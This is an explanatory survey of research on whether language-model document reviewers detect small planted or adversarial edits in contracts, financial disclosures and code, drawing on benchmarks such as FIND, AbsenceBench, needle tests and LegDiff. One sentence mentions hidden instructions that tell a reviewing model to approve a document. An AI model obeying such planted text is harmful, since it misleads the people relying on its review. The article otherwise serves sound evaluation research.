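# Do language model reviewers notice small adversarial edits in long documents?

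## What counts as noticing a small edit

People now use language models to review contracts, financial reports, scientific papers and computer code, often because the documents are too long for anyone to read closely. The model, called a reviewer here, reads the document and reports the problems it finds. How far people can rely on it depends partly on whether it catches a change of a few characters that alters what the document means or does. Researchers test this by putting such changes into documents and counting how many the reviewers report. The results also matter for scalable oversight, the project of supervising AI work that people cannot check unaided, often with the help of other AI systems.

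*On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) describes FIND, a dataset of long professional documents, including municipal bond disclosures, into which financial experts inserted errors. In one example, a sentence gives the certified "free cash" for fiscal year 2023 as $32,813,163, but the accompanying table gives $38,813,163. In Massachusetts, free cash is the unrestricted money that a city or town has left over from the previous year's operations. It is a factor in the community's credit rating, according to the Massachusetts Division of Local Services' *Free Cash* (2025).

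The two figures differ by one digit, which changes the amount by six million dollars. Either figure would be plausible for 2023, since the table's entries for the two years before are about $39.0 million and $24.9 million. A reader can catch the error only by comparing the sentence with the table cell.

"Small" here refers to the amount of text that changes. The free cash error is about as small as an edit can get, but others are not much bigger. In the dataset of financial passages from *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026), the median edit distance is 72 characters, or about a dozen words. Edit distance is roughly the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version into the other.

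### What would expose the edit

Edits differ in what a reader needs to recognize them. The free cash error is an inconsistency, meaning that two or more passages of one document cannot all be right. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar case, a report that gives growth as 10.9% near the front and 5.7% in a later table. A reviewer can catch this kind of error using only the document, but may have to compare pages that are far apart.

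An external conflict is an edit that contradicts a law or a fact outside the document. He and colleagues planted dates like "February 30, 2025", which a reader can reject with basic knowledge of the calendar. They also swapped financial terms, such as "price-to-book ratio" for "price-to-earnings ratio", and a reader has to know the difference to notice. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) altered contracts so that some clauses conflicted with statutes, and treated these conflicts separately from contradictions within the contract. Whether a reviewer catches an external conflict depends on what it knows or can look up.

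The hardest cases are coherent edits, which fit the rest of the document and break no law but harm someone. Suppose a contract limits a supplier's liability to $1 million, and someone raises the cap to $10 million everywhere it appears. The supplier could now lose ten times as much, but the contract is still consistent. Missing text can also cause harm without creating a contradiction for a reviewer to find. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, in which a contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses, such as lost profits). The omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the fee for the work.

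The boundaries are not entirely sharp. One of the planted errors in FIND is a sentence that puts deferred revenue expected after more than a year under short-term liabilities. Lovering and colleagues count it as an inconsistency, but the reader needs to know an accounting convention to spot it. The classification also depends on the rest of the document. If the free cash figure appeared only once, altering it would create no inconsistency within the document. It would still conflict with the state's records, because a Massachusetts community cannot spend free cash until the state's Director of Accounts has certified the amount.

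Checking a document against itself can only expose inconsistencies. Suppose two contracts both have a liability cap of $10 million throughout. In one, the parties agreed on $10 million. In the other, they agreed on $1 million and someone changed it afterwards. The two files may be identical, in which case no procedure that uses only the file can tell which one was altered. That takes other information, such as an earlier draft or knowledge of what the parties wanted.

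A language model trained on many contracts might remark that $10 million is a high cap for a contract of this size. But that remark again relies on outside knowledge, and an unaltered contract with a $10 million cap would prompt the same one. Kensho, the company behind FIND, calls internal consistency a "necessary condition" on its page *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), but plenty of bad documents are consistent. Even when a consistency check finds a contradiction, it does not show which passage is wrong. To find out, someone would have to look up the certified free cash figure, a step that Lovering and colleagues leave out of their task.

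### Comparing, searching and summarizing

The most useful outside information is a reference copy, a trusted earlier version of the same document. Ordinary software can compare the two versions and list every character that differs, so the raised liability cap is as easy to find as one that contradicts the rest of the document. The reviewer must still judge which differences matter, which can be hard if the new version has legitimate changes on every page.

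A reviewer without a reference copy has to search for edits without knowing whether there are any or what they would look like. The number of places to look also grows faster than the document does. A report with 500 figures contains 124,750 pairs of figures, and although most of those pairs are unrelated, the reviewer has to work out which ones are related. A good score at comparing a document with a reference copy is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer can find edits without one.

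Whether a model reports an edit also depends on what it was asked to do. The prompt in the FIND experiments instructs the model to find any contradictions or inconsistencies, ignore spelling and grammar, and think hard, and it includes worked examples of the errors to look for. Few people who paste a contract into a chat window write a prompt like that. Most ask for a summary or an opinion on whether the terms are fair. An accurate summary of a tampered contract repeats the tampered terms, and a model that writes one has done what the user asked. A summary that doesn't mention an edit is therefore not evidence that the model would miss it when asked to look for errors. Nor does a high detection rate under a find-the-errors prompt show that the model would mention the problem in a summary.

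### Scoring a reviewer

Experimenters also differ widely in what a reviewer must produce to be credited with noticing an edit. In their easiest test, Roy Choudhury and colleagues asked only whether a contract contained any discrepancy, so a "yes" given for the wrong reason counted as a success. Their harder tests asked for the type of contradiction, and then for the offending text together with an explanation. For FIND, a second language model judges the reports and accepts one if it makes clear that the reviewer found the planted error, even when the quoted evidence is incomplete. The test by He and colleagues is stricter in one respect, because the reviewer must both extract the right sentence and assign the error to the right one of 15 types. A reviewer that pointed to the correct sentence but mislabeled the problem would fail that test, though it might pass under FIND.

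Once the experimenters have decided what counts as a find, two numbers describe the result. Suppose they plant 10 edits in a contract and the reviewer files 8 reports, of which 6 match planted edits and 2 describe problems that do not exist.

- Recall is the share of the planted edits that the reviewer reports: 6 out of 10, or 60%.
- Precision is the share of its reports that are real problems: 6 out of 8, or 75%.
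- Each of the two mistaken reports is a false alarm.

Real documents complicate this because they contain mistakes that nobody planted. If one of the two unmatched reports describes a real mistake by the contract's original drafters, precision rises to 7 out of 8, while recall stays at 60% because it counts only planted edits. An experimenter can therefore calculate recall automatically, but needs people to check the unmatched reports to measure precision. Lovering and colleagues had experts check a sample of GPT-5's unmatched reports, and the experts judged a little over half of them to be real inconsistencies.

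Recall alone can badly mislead, because a reviewer that objects to everything has perfect recall. Something close to this happened in the yes-or-no test of Roy Choudhury and colleagues. On contracts from CUAD, a standard collection of commercial agreements, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of about 92%, but its precision was about 49% and its overall accuracy about 48%. These figures imply that roughly half of the contracts contained a planted edit, so answering "yes" every time would have been slightly more accurate. They also imply that the model answered "yes" for about 95% of the contracts without a planted edit.

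How much false alarms matter depends on how much work it takes to check them. Lovering and colleagues argue that even a reviewer with low precision can be helpful, since inconsistencies are often hard to find and easy to verify. That seems right for an author polishing a single report, but it is less reassuring for someone screening many documents in which tampering is rare. Suppose one of 1,000 contracts has been altered, and a reviewer catches 90% of altered contracts and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones. It will flag about 50 clean contracts and probably the altered one, for a precision of about 2%. The same reviewer would have a precision of about 95% in an experiment where half of the contracts were altered, so precision figures from such experiments do not carry over to settings where edits are rare.

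### Tokens, pages and context windows

Document length is a factor in nearly all of these experiments. Researchers measure it in tokens, the units in which language models read text. A token is about three quarters of an English word. The median document in FIND has about 35,000 tokens, which Kensho equates to 60 pages, and a quarter of the documents have 78,000 tokens (about 130 pages) or more. That is a little under 600 tokens per page.

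A model's context window is the most text, in tokens, that it can take in at once. At FIND's ratio, a window of 100,000 tokens would hold about 170 pages and a window of a million tokens about 1,700, minus the space needed for instructions and the model's output. If a document doesn't fit, it has to be cut or split into pieces, and the model may never see both halves of an inconsistency together. Even if the document fits, the model may miss the inconsistency. Models often do well on needle tests, which hide a sentence in a long text and ask a question that the sentence answers, but in these tests the model knows from the question what to look for, unlike a reviewer searching for an unknown error.

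### Planted and adversarial edits

A planted edit is one that experimenters put into a document so that they know what the reviewer should find. An adversarial edit comes from someone who wants the change to take effect without the reviewer noticing it. The same change of digit could be either one, but people choose the two kinds of edit differently, and most published detection rates come from edits that nobody chose for being hard to see. Instructions to the reviewing model, such as a hidden line telling it to approve the document, are a different problem because they work by redirecting the reviewer, not by escaping its notice.

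In some datasets the selection works in the opposite direction. Every planted error in FIND comes with the passages that prove it is an error, so a coherent edit like the raised liability cap would not qualify. Roy Choudhury et al. generated alterations with one language model and kept only those that a model judged to be strong, meaningful contradictions. He et al. also screened their generated errors with a model, and then with a team of five experts. These checks are sensible, because without them nobody could say what the right answer was. But they tend to remove the edits that a careful reader or a language model cannot recognize as wrong, and an adversary would want to keep exactly those. An adversary can also choose among many possible changes and needs only one to go unnoticed.

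Success at catching planted edits may overstate success at catching adversarial ones. Kensho reports a recall of 76% for GPT-5.5 on FIND, where the errors were designed to be provable from the document. That result doesn't set a lower limit on recall for edits designed to be missed.

The gap could be smaller than this suggests, because an adversary's edit has to achieve something, while a planted error does not. A reviewer might reasonably pass over a planted error in a footnote that no one cares about, but an edit worth making will often change a price, a deadline or a liability clause, which a competent reviewer should examine first. Planted edits cannot show how these two effects balance out, so measuring that would take experiments in which someone is actually trying to get a change past the reviewer.

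## What tests of long-context reading show

A reviewer looking for inconsistencies has to connect passages that may be a hundred pages apart. Much of what researchers know about how models handle documents of that length comes from needle tests, which are easy to build and score. The programmer Greg Kamradt published the original one in 2023. As *Nevermind* (2024) describes it, the test inserts one sentence into a long run of essays by the investor Paul Graham. The sentence says the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. The model gets the whole text and the question "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?" Testers repeat this with the sentence at different depths and in texts of different lengths.

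*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, leading models of 2023, struggled with the needle-in-a-haystack test. Newer models get almost everything right. The test is also easier than it looks, because the question repeats the words of the needle and the answer comes right after them. A person could pass by searching for those words, without reading any of the essays.

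Also in 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models were worst at using information in the middle of long inputs, an effect they called "lost in the middle". Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, describe the result as a U-shaped curve, with accuracy highest when the relevant passage came at the beginning or end of the input and lowest when it came in between. Later models show the effect less consistently. In Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models, moving a needle through 11 positions made no notable difference. In another task from the same study, though, models did best when the detail they had to reproduce came early. *Not All Needles Are Found*, which covers four models including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, also reports that reliability depends on how facts are spread through the text. Position can therefore still matter,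 but a current reviewer is not necessarily weakest on the middle pages.

### Harder needle tests

NoLiMa, a test by Modarressi and colleagues (2025), removes the words that the question and the needle share. In an example that Chroma quotes, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle mentions that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Scores on NoLiMa drop significantly as the input grows. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts the test to inputs of up to a million characters and requires the model to cite the text that supports its answer. An answer with a citation is closer to what a reviewer has to produce, and it makes lucky guesses easier to spot.

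*Hidden in the Haystack* (2025) tested 11 models in more than 150,000 runs and found that they have more trouble when the needle, the passage that answers a question, is smaller. This suggests that models may also have trouble catching one-digit edits, but the comparison is loose because an edit changes a passage that was already there.

AI companies now often report scores on MRCR, short for multi-round co-reference resolution, in which the input contains several near-identical items and the model must return a particular one. Mai and Attia, in *HELM Long Context*, explain how OpenAI's version works:

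1. The input is a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps requesting short pieces of writing, such as riddles, letters and scenes from plays, and an assistant supplies them.
2. Some of the requests are identical. The user might ask for a riddle about cars eight times and get eight different riddles.
3. At the end, the prompt asks for one of them by number, for example the sixth riddle about cars, with a random string of letters and digits in front.
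4. A program checks the response. If the string is missing, the score is zero. Otherwise the score depends on how closely the text matches the real sixth riddle.

The words "riddle about cars" match all eight riddles equally well, so the model has to search for those words and also keep track of the riddles' order. A wrong riddle can earn partial credit for the characters it shares with the right one, so a score of 90% does not mean the model picked the right riddle 90% of the time.

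In September 2025, the best score in Mai and Attia's comparison was about 26%, on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Scores have risen quickly since then. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports scores on the eight-item version of the test for the two longest input ranges. CodingFleet, which sells access to models, reproduces OpenAI's figures for two models from earlier in 2026.

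| Model | 64,000–128,000 tokens | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100.0% | 96.3% |

GPT-6 Astra can therefore pick out one of eight similar items from a text longer than almost any contract or report. Its performance barely drops on very long texts, whereas GPT-5.4's dropped severely.

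On tests that require more steps, scores still drop as the input gets longer, at least for models from mid-2026. In GraphWalks, the model gets a long list of connections between points in a network and has to trace outward from one point. According to Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on one version of the task at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. A longer input also contains a bigger network to trace, which could also explain the drop.

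### Context Rot

The software company Chroma tried to separate those two effects by keeping each question and needle fixed and changing only the amount of irrelevant text around them. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at eight input lengths. In every experiment, performance fell as the input got longer.

The researchers wrote eight needles for each question, some close to its wording and some only loosely related. As inputs grew longer, accuracy fell faster on the loosely related needles than on the close matches. The better models could answer from the loosely related needles when inputs were short, so these needles were not too hard in themselves.

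Text that nearly answers the question also lowers accuracy. In one test, models had to find the best writing advice that the narrator got from a college classmate, and the researchers added sentences about advice from a professor or the worst advice from a classmate. One such sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew as the input got longer. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Professional documents contain many of these near misses. For example, a municipal disclosure may give free cash for three different years, and a model looking for one year's figure could easily pick another's.

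The evidence is mixed on whether a needle is harder to find when it fits its surroundings. In Graham's essays, which often discuss writing, models found sentences about information retrieval more easily than sentences about writing. In research papers, the difference was minimal. This matters for adversarial edits because an altered contract clause still looks like a contract clause, while many needles are plainly out of place. Surprisingly, all 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. Chroma doesn't explain why models did worse when the sentences were in order, as they normally are in documents people want reviewed.

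In a more realistic experiment, models answered 306 questions about a user's past conversations with a chatbot. The models got either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All of them did better with the short version. Letting the models reason before answering helped with both versions, but a gap remained. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the full history did not include the dates needed to answer the question, although the dates were there.

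In the simplest task, the researchers gave models up to 10,000 repetitions of a word, such as "apple", with one variant, such as "apples", somewhere in the sequence, and told them to copy the text exactly. All the models got worse as the sequence grew, and some produced words that were not in the input. But Claude Opus 4 sometimes stopped to point out the odd word, usually in sequences of 2,500 words or more. So a model can notice a one-letter change without being asked to look for errors, at least when every other word in the text is the same.

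These models are more than a year old, and the MRCR results suggest that current models would lose less accuracy as inputs get longer. Chroma also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it works on retrieval software, which people use to avoid giving models long inputs. But it published its code, and the difference in results between 300 and 113,000 tokens is hard to explain by anything except the added text.

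### When the text contains two answers

In most needle tests, the text supports only one answer. Kurfalı and Östling instead planted three conflicting answers. They added sentences naming three different capitals of Xaltruvia, a made-up country, to 5,000 words of Wikipedia text, then asked a model for the capital. In other versions, they asked about a treaty or a biological genus.

Across ten models, 82.6% of the answers gave only one name, 14.2% mentioned more than one, and in 3.1% the model declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. The name a model chose depended partly on how often it appeared, and even on how it was spelled. Kurfalı (2026) uses the term "conflict blindness" for this behavior, in which a model gives an answer that part of the text supports and ignores the part that is incompatible with it.

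Most of the ten models were small, and none was among the strongest of its time. The researchers also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 50 of the documents, and both consistently detected the contradiction and usually refused to settle on one answer. This suggests that better models might not have the problem, but GPT-5.2 did poorly in a follow-up experiment. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, gave 12 models collections of news articles with two conflicting sentences, such as ones naming different people as the original lead singer of the same invented band. The two sentences were often in different languages. GPT-5.2 gave both names in none of 2,400 cases with about 1,000 words of text, and in 13 with about 25,000 words.

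The prompt in that experiment told the model to answer with only the full name, so a model that noticed the conflict could not mention it without breaking that instruction. When Östling and Kurfalı removed the instruction, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 1,113 of 3,000 cases (37%) with the short text. The zero under the stricter prompt is therefore weak evidence of what the model could detect. Still, 37% is low for two sentences within 1,000 words of each other. The smaller GPT-5-nano also did worse with longer text under the looser prompt, giving both names in 367 of 3,000 cases with the short text and 12 with the long one.

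The researchers kept reasoning to a minimum to make the models comparable and because computing budgets for information retrieval are typically limited. They caution that the results may not hold for models that reason at length. They also point to the FIND experiments, in which strong models that were told to look for contradictions found more than half of them. The conflicting needles instead measure what a model reports unprompted during an ordinary task. A person who asks a model for the liability cap in a contract and gets a single number learns very little about whether the contract also contains a different one.

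### Why a needle score does not predict review quality

A needle test requires less of a model than reviewing does, because the question tells the model what to look for. With the free cash error in FIND, a strong current model would probably have no trouble giving the figure in the sentence and the figure in the table if asked for each in turn. A reviewer has to single out that figure among hundreds without being told that it matters, find the other place where it appears, compare the two, and decide that the difference is a mistake. Needle tests measure only the finding. A poor score suggests that a model will review badly, since a model that can't find a passage when given a description of it is unlikely to find an unknown error. A perfect score rules out only one of the reasons a model might miss the error.

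Attention, the mechanism models use to connect passages, helps explain why having a question makes such a difference. As the model processes each token, it scores the earlier tokens for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It does this by raising the number e, about 2.72, to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Tokens with larger weights have more influence on what the model computes next.

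Suppose that one passage, treated here as a single token, scores s points higher than N others, which all have the same score. Only differences between scores affect the weights, so the others can count as zero. Each of them then adds e⁰ = 1 to the total, and the weight of the passage is

eˢ / (eˢ + N).

With s = 10, eˢ is about 22,000. The passage gets a weight of 0.81 among 5,000 other tokens but only 0.18 among 100,000, although it is exactly as relevant as before. A stronger match holds up much better, and a weaker one gets lost even in a short document:

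| Lead over the other tokens (s) | 5,000 others | 100,000 others | 1 million others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

A needle question that repeats the needle's wording would plausibly produce a large lead. This fits Chroma's finding that accuracy fell faster when question and needle were less alike. For a reviewer, the closest thing to a question is the document itself. When the model reaches the table cell labeled "free cash", the label may direct attention back to the earlier sentence, but it may also direct it to every other mention of free cash. The model has to do something similar for every other cell in the table.

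The calculation is too simple to predict a detection rate. Real models have many layers, each with many sets of attention weights called heads, and some heads can specialize in exact matches. Training can also widen the gaps between scores. To keep the same weight among 20 times as many tokens, a passage needs a score lead only about 3 points larger, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A model that reasons before it answers can copy a relevant figure into its notes, which brings the figure closer and lets the model search again with a specific question. GPT-6 Astra's scores show that dilution is not a hard limit for retrieval. Chroma did not establish what caused its results, so dilution is at most a partial explanation of them.

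Doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the number of pairs of statements that might conflict, however well a model retrieves. A document with n statements has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 statements make 499,500 pairs and 2,000 make 1,999,000. A needle test still has one question and one needle when its length doubles.

A sensible reviewer does not check every pair of statements, because headings, defined terms and dates rule out most of them. A clause about delivery dates, for example, will rarely conflict with one about arbitration. Attention computes scores for pairs of tokens throughout the document, but these scores reflect what was useful in training, and a high score does not mean that two statements contradict each other. If the model checked every pair in the shorter document in its written reasoning, it would need about 25 million tokens, at 50 tokens per pair. It therefore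 has to choose which pairs to compare, and it can miss an error because it never chose the right pair.

Only tests on real documents can measure how well models choose which pairs of statements to compare. Lovering and colleagues planted errors in financial reports and found that recall fell as the documents got longer. False alarms could also become a problem. If a reviewer compared every pair and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would raise about 5 false alarms in a document with 1,000 statements and about 20 in one with 2,000, even if each document contained only one adversarial edit.

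## Comparing two versions of a document

A reference copy makes it much easier to choose what to compare. Each line of the trusted version has one natural counterpart in the new version, so a document with 1,000 lines needs about 1,000 comparisons instead of 499,500. Leading models of early 2025 still did poorly at this, as Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues found in *AbsenceBench* (2025). Their test gives a model an original document and a copy that lacks about 10% of the lines, and asks it to list the missing ones. The 4,302 instances come from three domains:

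- Poems of 100 to 1,000 lines. The prompt presents the copy as a student's attempt to recite the poem from memory.
- Number sequences in ascending, descending or random order. For example, the original might run 117, 121, 125, 129, while the copy skips 121.
- Pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a code base that a programmer submits for review. The document lists the lines of code that the request adds or deletes, and the model has to check whether any of these changes have dropped out.

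The original and the copy together average 5,000 tokens, or roughly eight pages. A simple program could solve every instance by comparing the two line by line.

Fu and colleagues score the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a copy of a 100-line poem is missing 10 lines, and the model lists 12 lines as missing, of which 8 really are. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 67%, and its F1 is about 73%. If the model instead listed all 100 lines, its recall would be 100%, but its precision would be 10% and its F1 about 18%.

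The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2%. No model scored above 40.0% on pull requests.

| Model | Average | Pull requests | Numbers | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2% | 30.9% | 95.4% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6% | 40.0% | 96.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 35.7% | 91.4% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6% | 26.2% | 85.2% | 79.3% |
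| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | 36.2% | 57.5% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 39.4% | 48.1% | 38.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 14.7% | 17.3% | 21.9% | 4.9% |

Mixtral-8x7B had a perfect score on a needle test of the same length. GPT-4o nearly matched the best score on pull requests, despite being far behind on poems and numbers. Every model except Mixtral scored between 23% and 40% on pull requests, so the cause of their low scores had little to do with their ability at the other two tasks.

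Reasoning raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly, by an average of 7.9%, or about 5 points. It used about 8,000 extra tokens per document, nearly three times the length of the average original. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were writing out the document again in their reasoning to find the gaps.

In a further experiment, Fu and colleagues varied the share of missing lines between 0 and 50%. Surprisingly, models did worse when fewer lines were missing. The researchers suggest that heavy deletion removes whole runs of lines, which a model can copy out without interruption, while scattered deletions keep interrupting it. The scoring may also contribute to this result. Suppose a model finds 80% of the missing lines in a 1,000-line poem and wrongly lists 3% of the lines that are still there. Its F1 is 87% if 500 lines are missing and 68% if 50 are, although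 its ability to tell missing lines from present ones is the same in both cases. If only one line is missing, the model will probably list it along with about 30 false alarms.

That last case is the closest to an adversarial edit, because someone who wants a change to go unnoticed has little reason to delete a tenth of the document. AbsenceBench also chooses which lines to delete at random, so most of its deletions would benefit no one.

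### Removed lines and inserted lines

Fu and colleagues also tested whether models have trouble with edits in general or only with removals. They inserted lines into poems and pull requests, at the same rate as the removals, and had three models list the additions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 99.5% on inserted lines in poems, compared with 73.5% on removed ones. On pull requests, it scored 97.1% on insertions and 35.7% on removals. The average gap between insertion and removal scores, across the three models and both domains, was 56.9 points.

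This comparison is not quite fair. The inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, and the models were told to look for lines about Harry Potter, so a model could pick them out of a piece of code without looking at the original.

*The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to AbsenceBench with three of the same authors, used insertions that suited the documents, such as invented clauses for contracts and invented code for pull requests. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still found nearly all the lines inserted into pull requests, but did much worse on removed lines. The gap between finding insertions and finding removals therefore seems real, though 56.9 points may well overstate it.

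### Why removals are harder to find

Fu and colleagues trace the problem to attention. The model scores an earlier token's relevance using a key, which is a vector computed from that token. An inserted line has tokens, and therefore keys, that the model can attend to, but a deleted line leaves none at the gap in the copy.

They tested this idea by marking each gap with a placeholder, either the words "missing line" in angle brackets or a row of ten underscores. Scores rose by an average of 35.7%, or about 16 points. The worded placeholder worked better, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 66.9% to 83.3% and Llama 4 Maverick from 40.2% to 62.1%.

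The result fits the explanation, but besides supplying a key, a placeholder marks where lines are missing and how many. The model can then read the line before the placeholder, find the same line in the original, and copy whatever follows it. Without placeholders, it has to keep its place in two long sequences whose line positions differ more after every deletion. Placeholders would help just as much if the difficulty were this alignment rather than the lack of a key.

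Even with the gaps marked, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 64.9% on pull requests and the other two models 46.8%, so a lack of attention keys for the missing text can't fully explain the low scores there.

If the original and the copy swap places, every missing line becomes an extra one, so a file comparison program would handle removals and insertions the same way. A language model might not, because it reads in order and each token can draw only on earlier ones. Fu and colleagues and Tong and colleagues both put the original first in their prompts. When the model reaches an inserted line in the copy, it can look back through the original and find no match. But when it reads a line in the original that the copy lacks, it hasn't seen the copy yet. It has to come back to that line later, and nothing in the copy points to it.

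This would explain the asymmetry without assuming that attention cannot detect missing text. An easy test would be to put the copy first and ask what the second document adds. Another result gives some support to this explanation. When Fu and colleagues moved the detailed instructions from before the documents to after them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poems fell from 78.8% to 66.1%, so having the instructions before processing the documents seems to help.

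Tong and colleagues provide some evidence for the alignment explanation. They put stray spaces inside words, as a poor scan might, and found that this reduced detection of removed lines more than of inserted ones. The spaces barely affected GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on single math problems, which involve no comparison between documents. In pull requests, spaces at regular positions raised the scores for removed lines, perhaps because they broke up long function names. The deleted lines leave the same gaps with or without the spaces, so the missing keys cannot explain that improvement, and matching lines of dense code must be part of the difficulty.

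None of these experiments measures what attention does inside a model at a gap. Alignment and reading order seem at least as plausible as the original explanation, and all three could contribute.

### Later models

The AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists only models from the original experiment, and the top score is still 71.2%. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a proposal by other researchers for a standard format for describing AI benchmarks, includes a rerun of 3,278 AbsenceBench examples with Claude Sonnet 4, the successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences.

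Claude Sonnet 4 scored well even though a gap in a poem gives it nothing to attend to, as was true for its predecessor, so attention evidently does not make the task impossible. However, the scores somewhat overstate the model's performance. In the first run, it often stopped following the instructions on long inputs, and its F1 over all examples was only 71.3%. The researchers then ran the examples in smaller batches, checked the outputs for completeness and repeated the batches that failed, which raised F1 to 96.1%.

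On pull requests, Claude Sonnet 4 had an F1 score of 44.7%. It found nearly every missing line, with a recall of 99.9%, but its precision was only 28.8% because it listed about 13 lines per pull request when fewer than 4 were missing. A vaguer prompt, which did not tell the model to concentrate on changed lines, doubled the length of the lists and lowered the F1 score to 23.4%.

Fu and colleagues report only F1 for the 2025 models, so the models' low scores on pull requests may also have come largely from false alarms. False alarms do less harm than omissions. Someone given a list of 13 lines that includes all 4 missing ones can check it in a minute or two, but a short list that leaves out the important line is worse than no list.

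Models can also overlook differences altogether. *BDiff* (2025) introduces a program for comparing versions of code and also tests language models on the task, using 2,977 pairs of files that all differed. GPT-5-mini, a small model, reported no difference for 183 pairs, or about 6%. The comparison tool in Git, the standard software for tracking versions of code, processed every pair.

### Missing content when the wording differs

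Reviewers often have to compare documents that were never copies of each other, such as a summary and its source, and line-by-line comparison doesn't work for these. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied clinical notes that summarize doctor-patient conversations. They built pairs of notes that differed in one respect. In 293 pairs, one note lacked a fact from the conversation, and in 202 pairs, one note contained an added or altered statement. A reviewer then scored each note against the transcript.

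The researchers tried eight versions of the reviewer, which differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the answer was a verdict or a score, and whether the model answered once or eight times. They measured how often the flawed note got a lower score than the intact version, counting ties as half, so that guessing would give 50%. The figure was 79% to 94% for added or altered statements and 50% to 63% for omissions. Two of the versions showed the same gap when the researchers switched from a GPT model to a Gemini model.

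In practice, a reviewer gets only one note and has to decide whether to flag it. The version that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference small enough to be noise.

Fox and colleagues found a substitute for placeholders, which only someone who already knows what is missing could insert. The reviewer first lists the facts in the transcript, then checks whether each one is in the note. This replaces one vague question about omissions with many specific ones. One system that works this way flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. Another, which did everything in a single prompt, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%.

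This is better evidence than the placeholder experiment for the idea that models need something to look for, because the list doesn't show where the gap is. But the models still missed most omissions. The original eight reviewers also worked without reasoning and gave short answers, so their results don't show the best that current models can do.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gives another reason to check false alarms before concluding that a reviewer can detect omissions. Models reviewed lists of acceptable answers to a question. In one set of 114 lists, a frontier model caught 94% of the wrongly included answers and 64% of the missing ones, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the correct lists. The 9-point difference between its detection rate for missing answers and this false alarm rate is too small to rule out chance. For wrongly included answers, the corresponding difference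 was 30 points.

### Changes of wording and changes of meaning

Comparison software catches every changed character, including those in passages that were rephrased without altering their meaning. When a paragraph has been heavily rephrased, the software marks most of it as different, and a real change is easy to miss among the harmless ones. *Fine-Grained Semantic Comparison of Legal Documents using LLMs* (Rykov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called LegDiff to test whether models can do better.

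LegDiff has 154 pairs of paragraphs from nine Russian legal codes, each with an older and a newer version of the same provision. Annotators marked the passages that differ and labeled them as contradictions or additions. Contradictions are passages that fill the same role but are incompatible, such as when one version requires a tax registration notice and the other requires an extract from the taxpayer register. Additions are new information that appears in only one version, such as a duty to provide a hard copy on request. The remaining passages count as equivalent, and Claude Opus 4.6 rephrased them so that matching words would not be enough to recognize them.

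The model has to divide both paragraphs into passages, pair them up and label each pair. It gets credit only if the label is right and at least 80% of the distinct words across its passages and the annotators' appear in both. The researchers compared the models with difflib, a standard text comparison tool, and treated every replacement it found as a contradiction. Each label has its own F1 score.

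| | Contradictions | Additions | Equivalent passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original wording** | | | |
| difflib | 40.2% | 60.2% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.8% | 68.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.4% | 70.5% | 96.4% |
| **After rephrasing** | | | |
| difflib | 7.6% | 34.8% | 23.2% |
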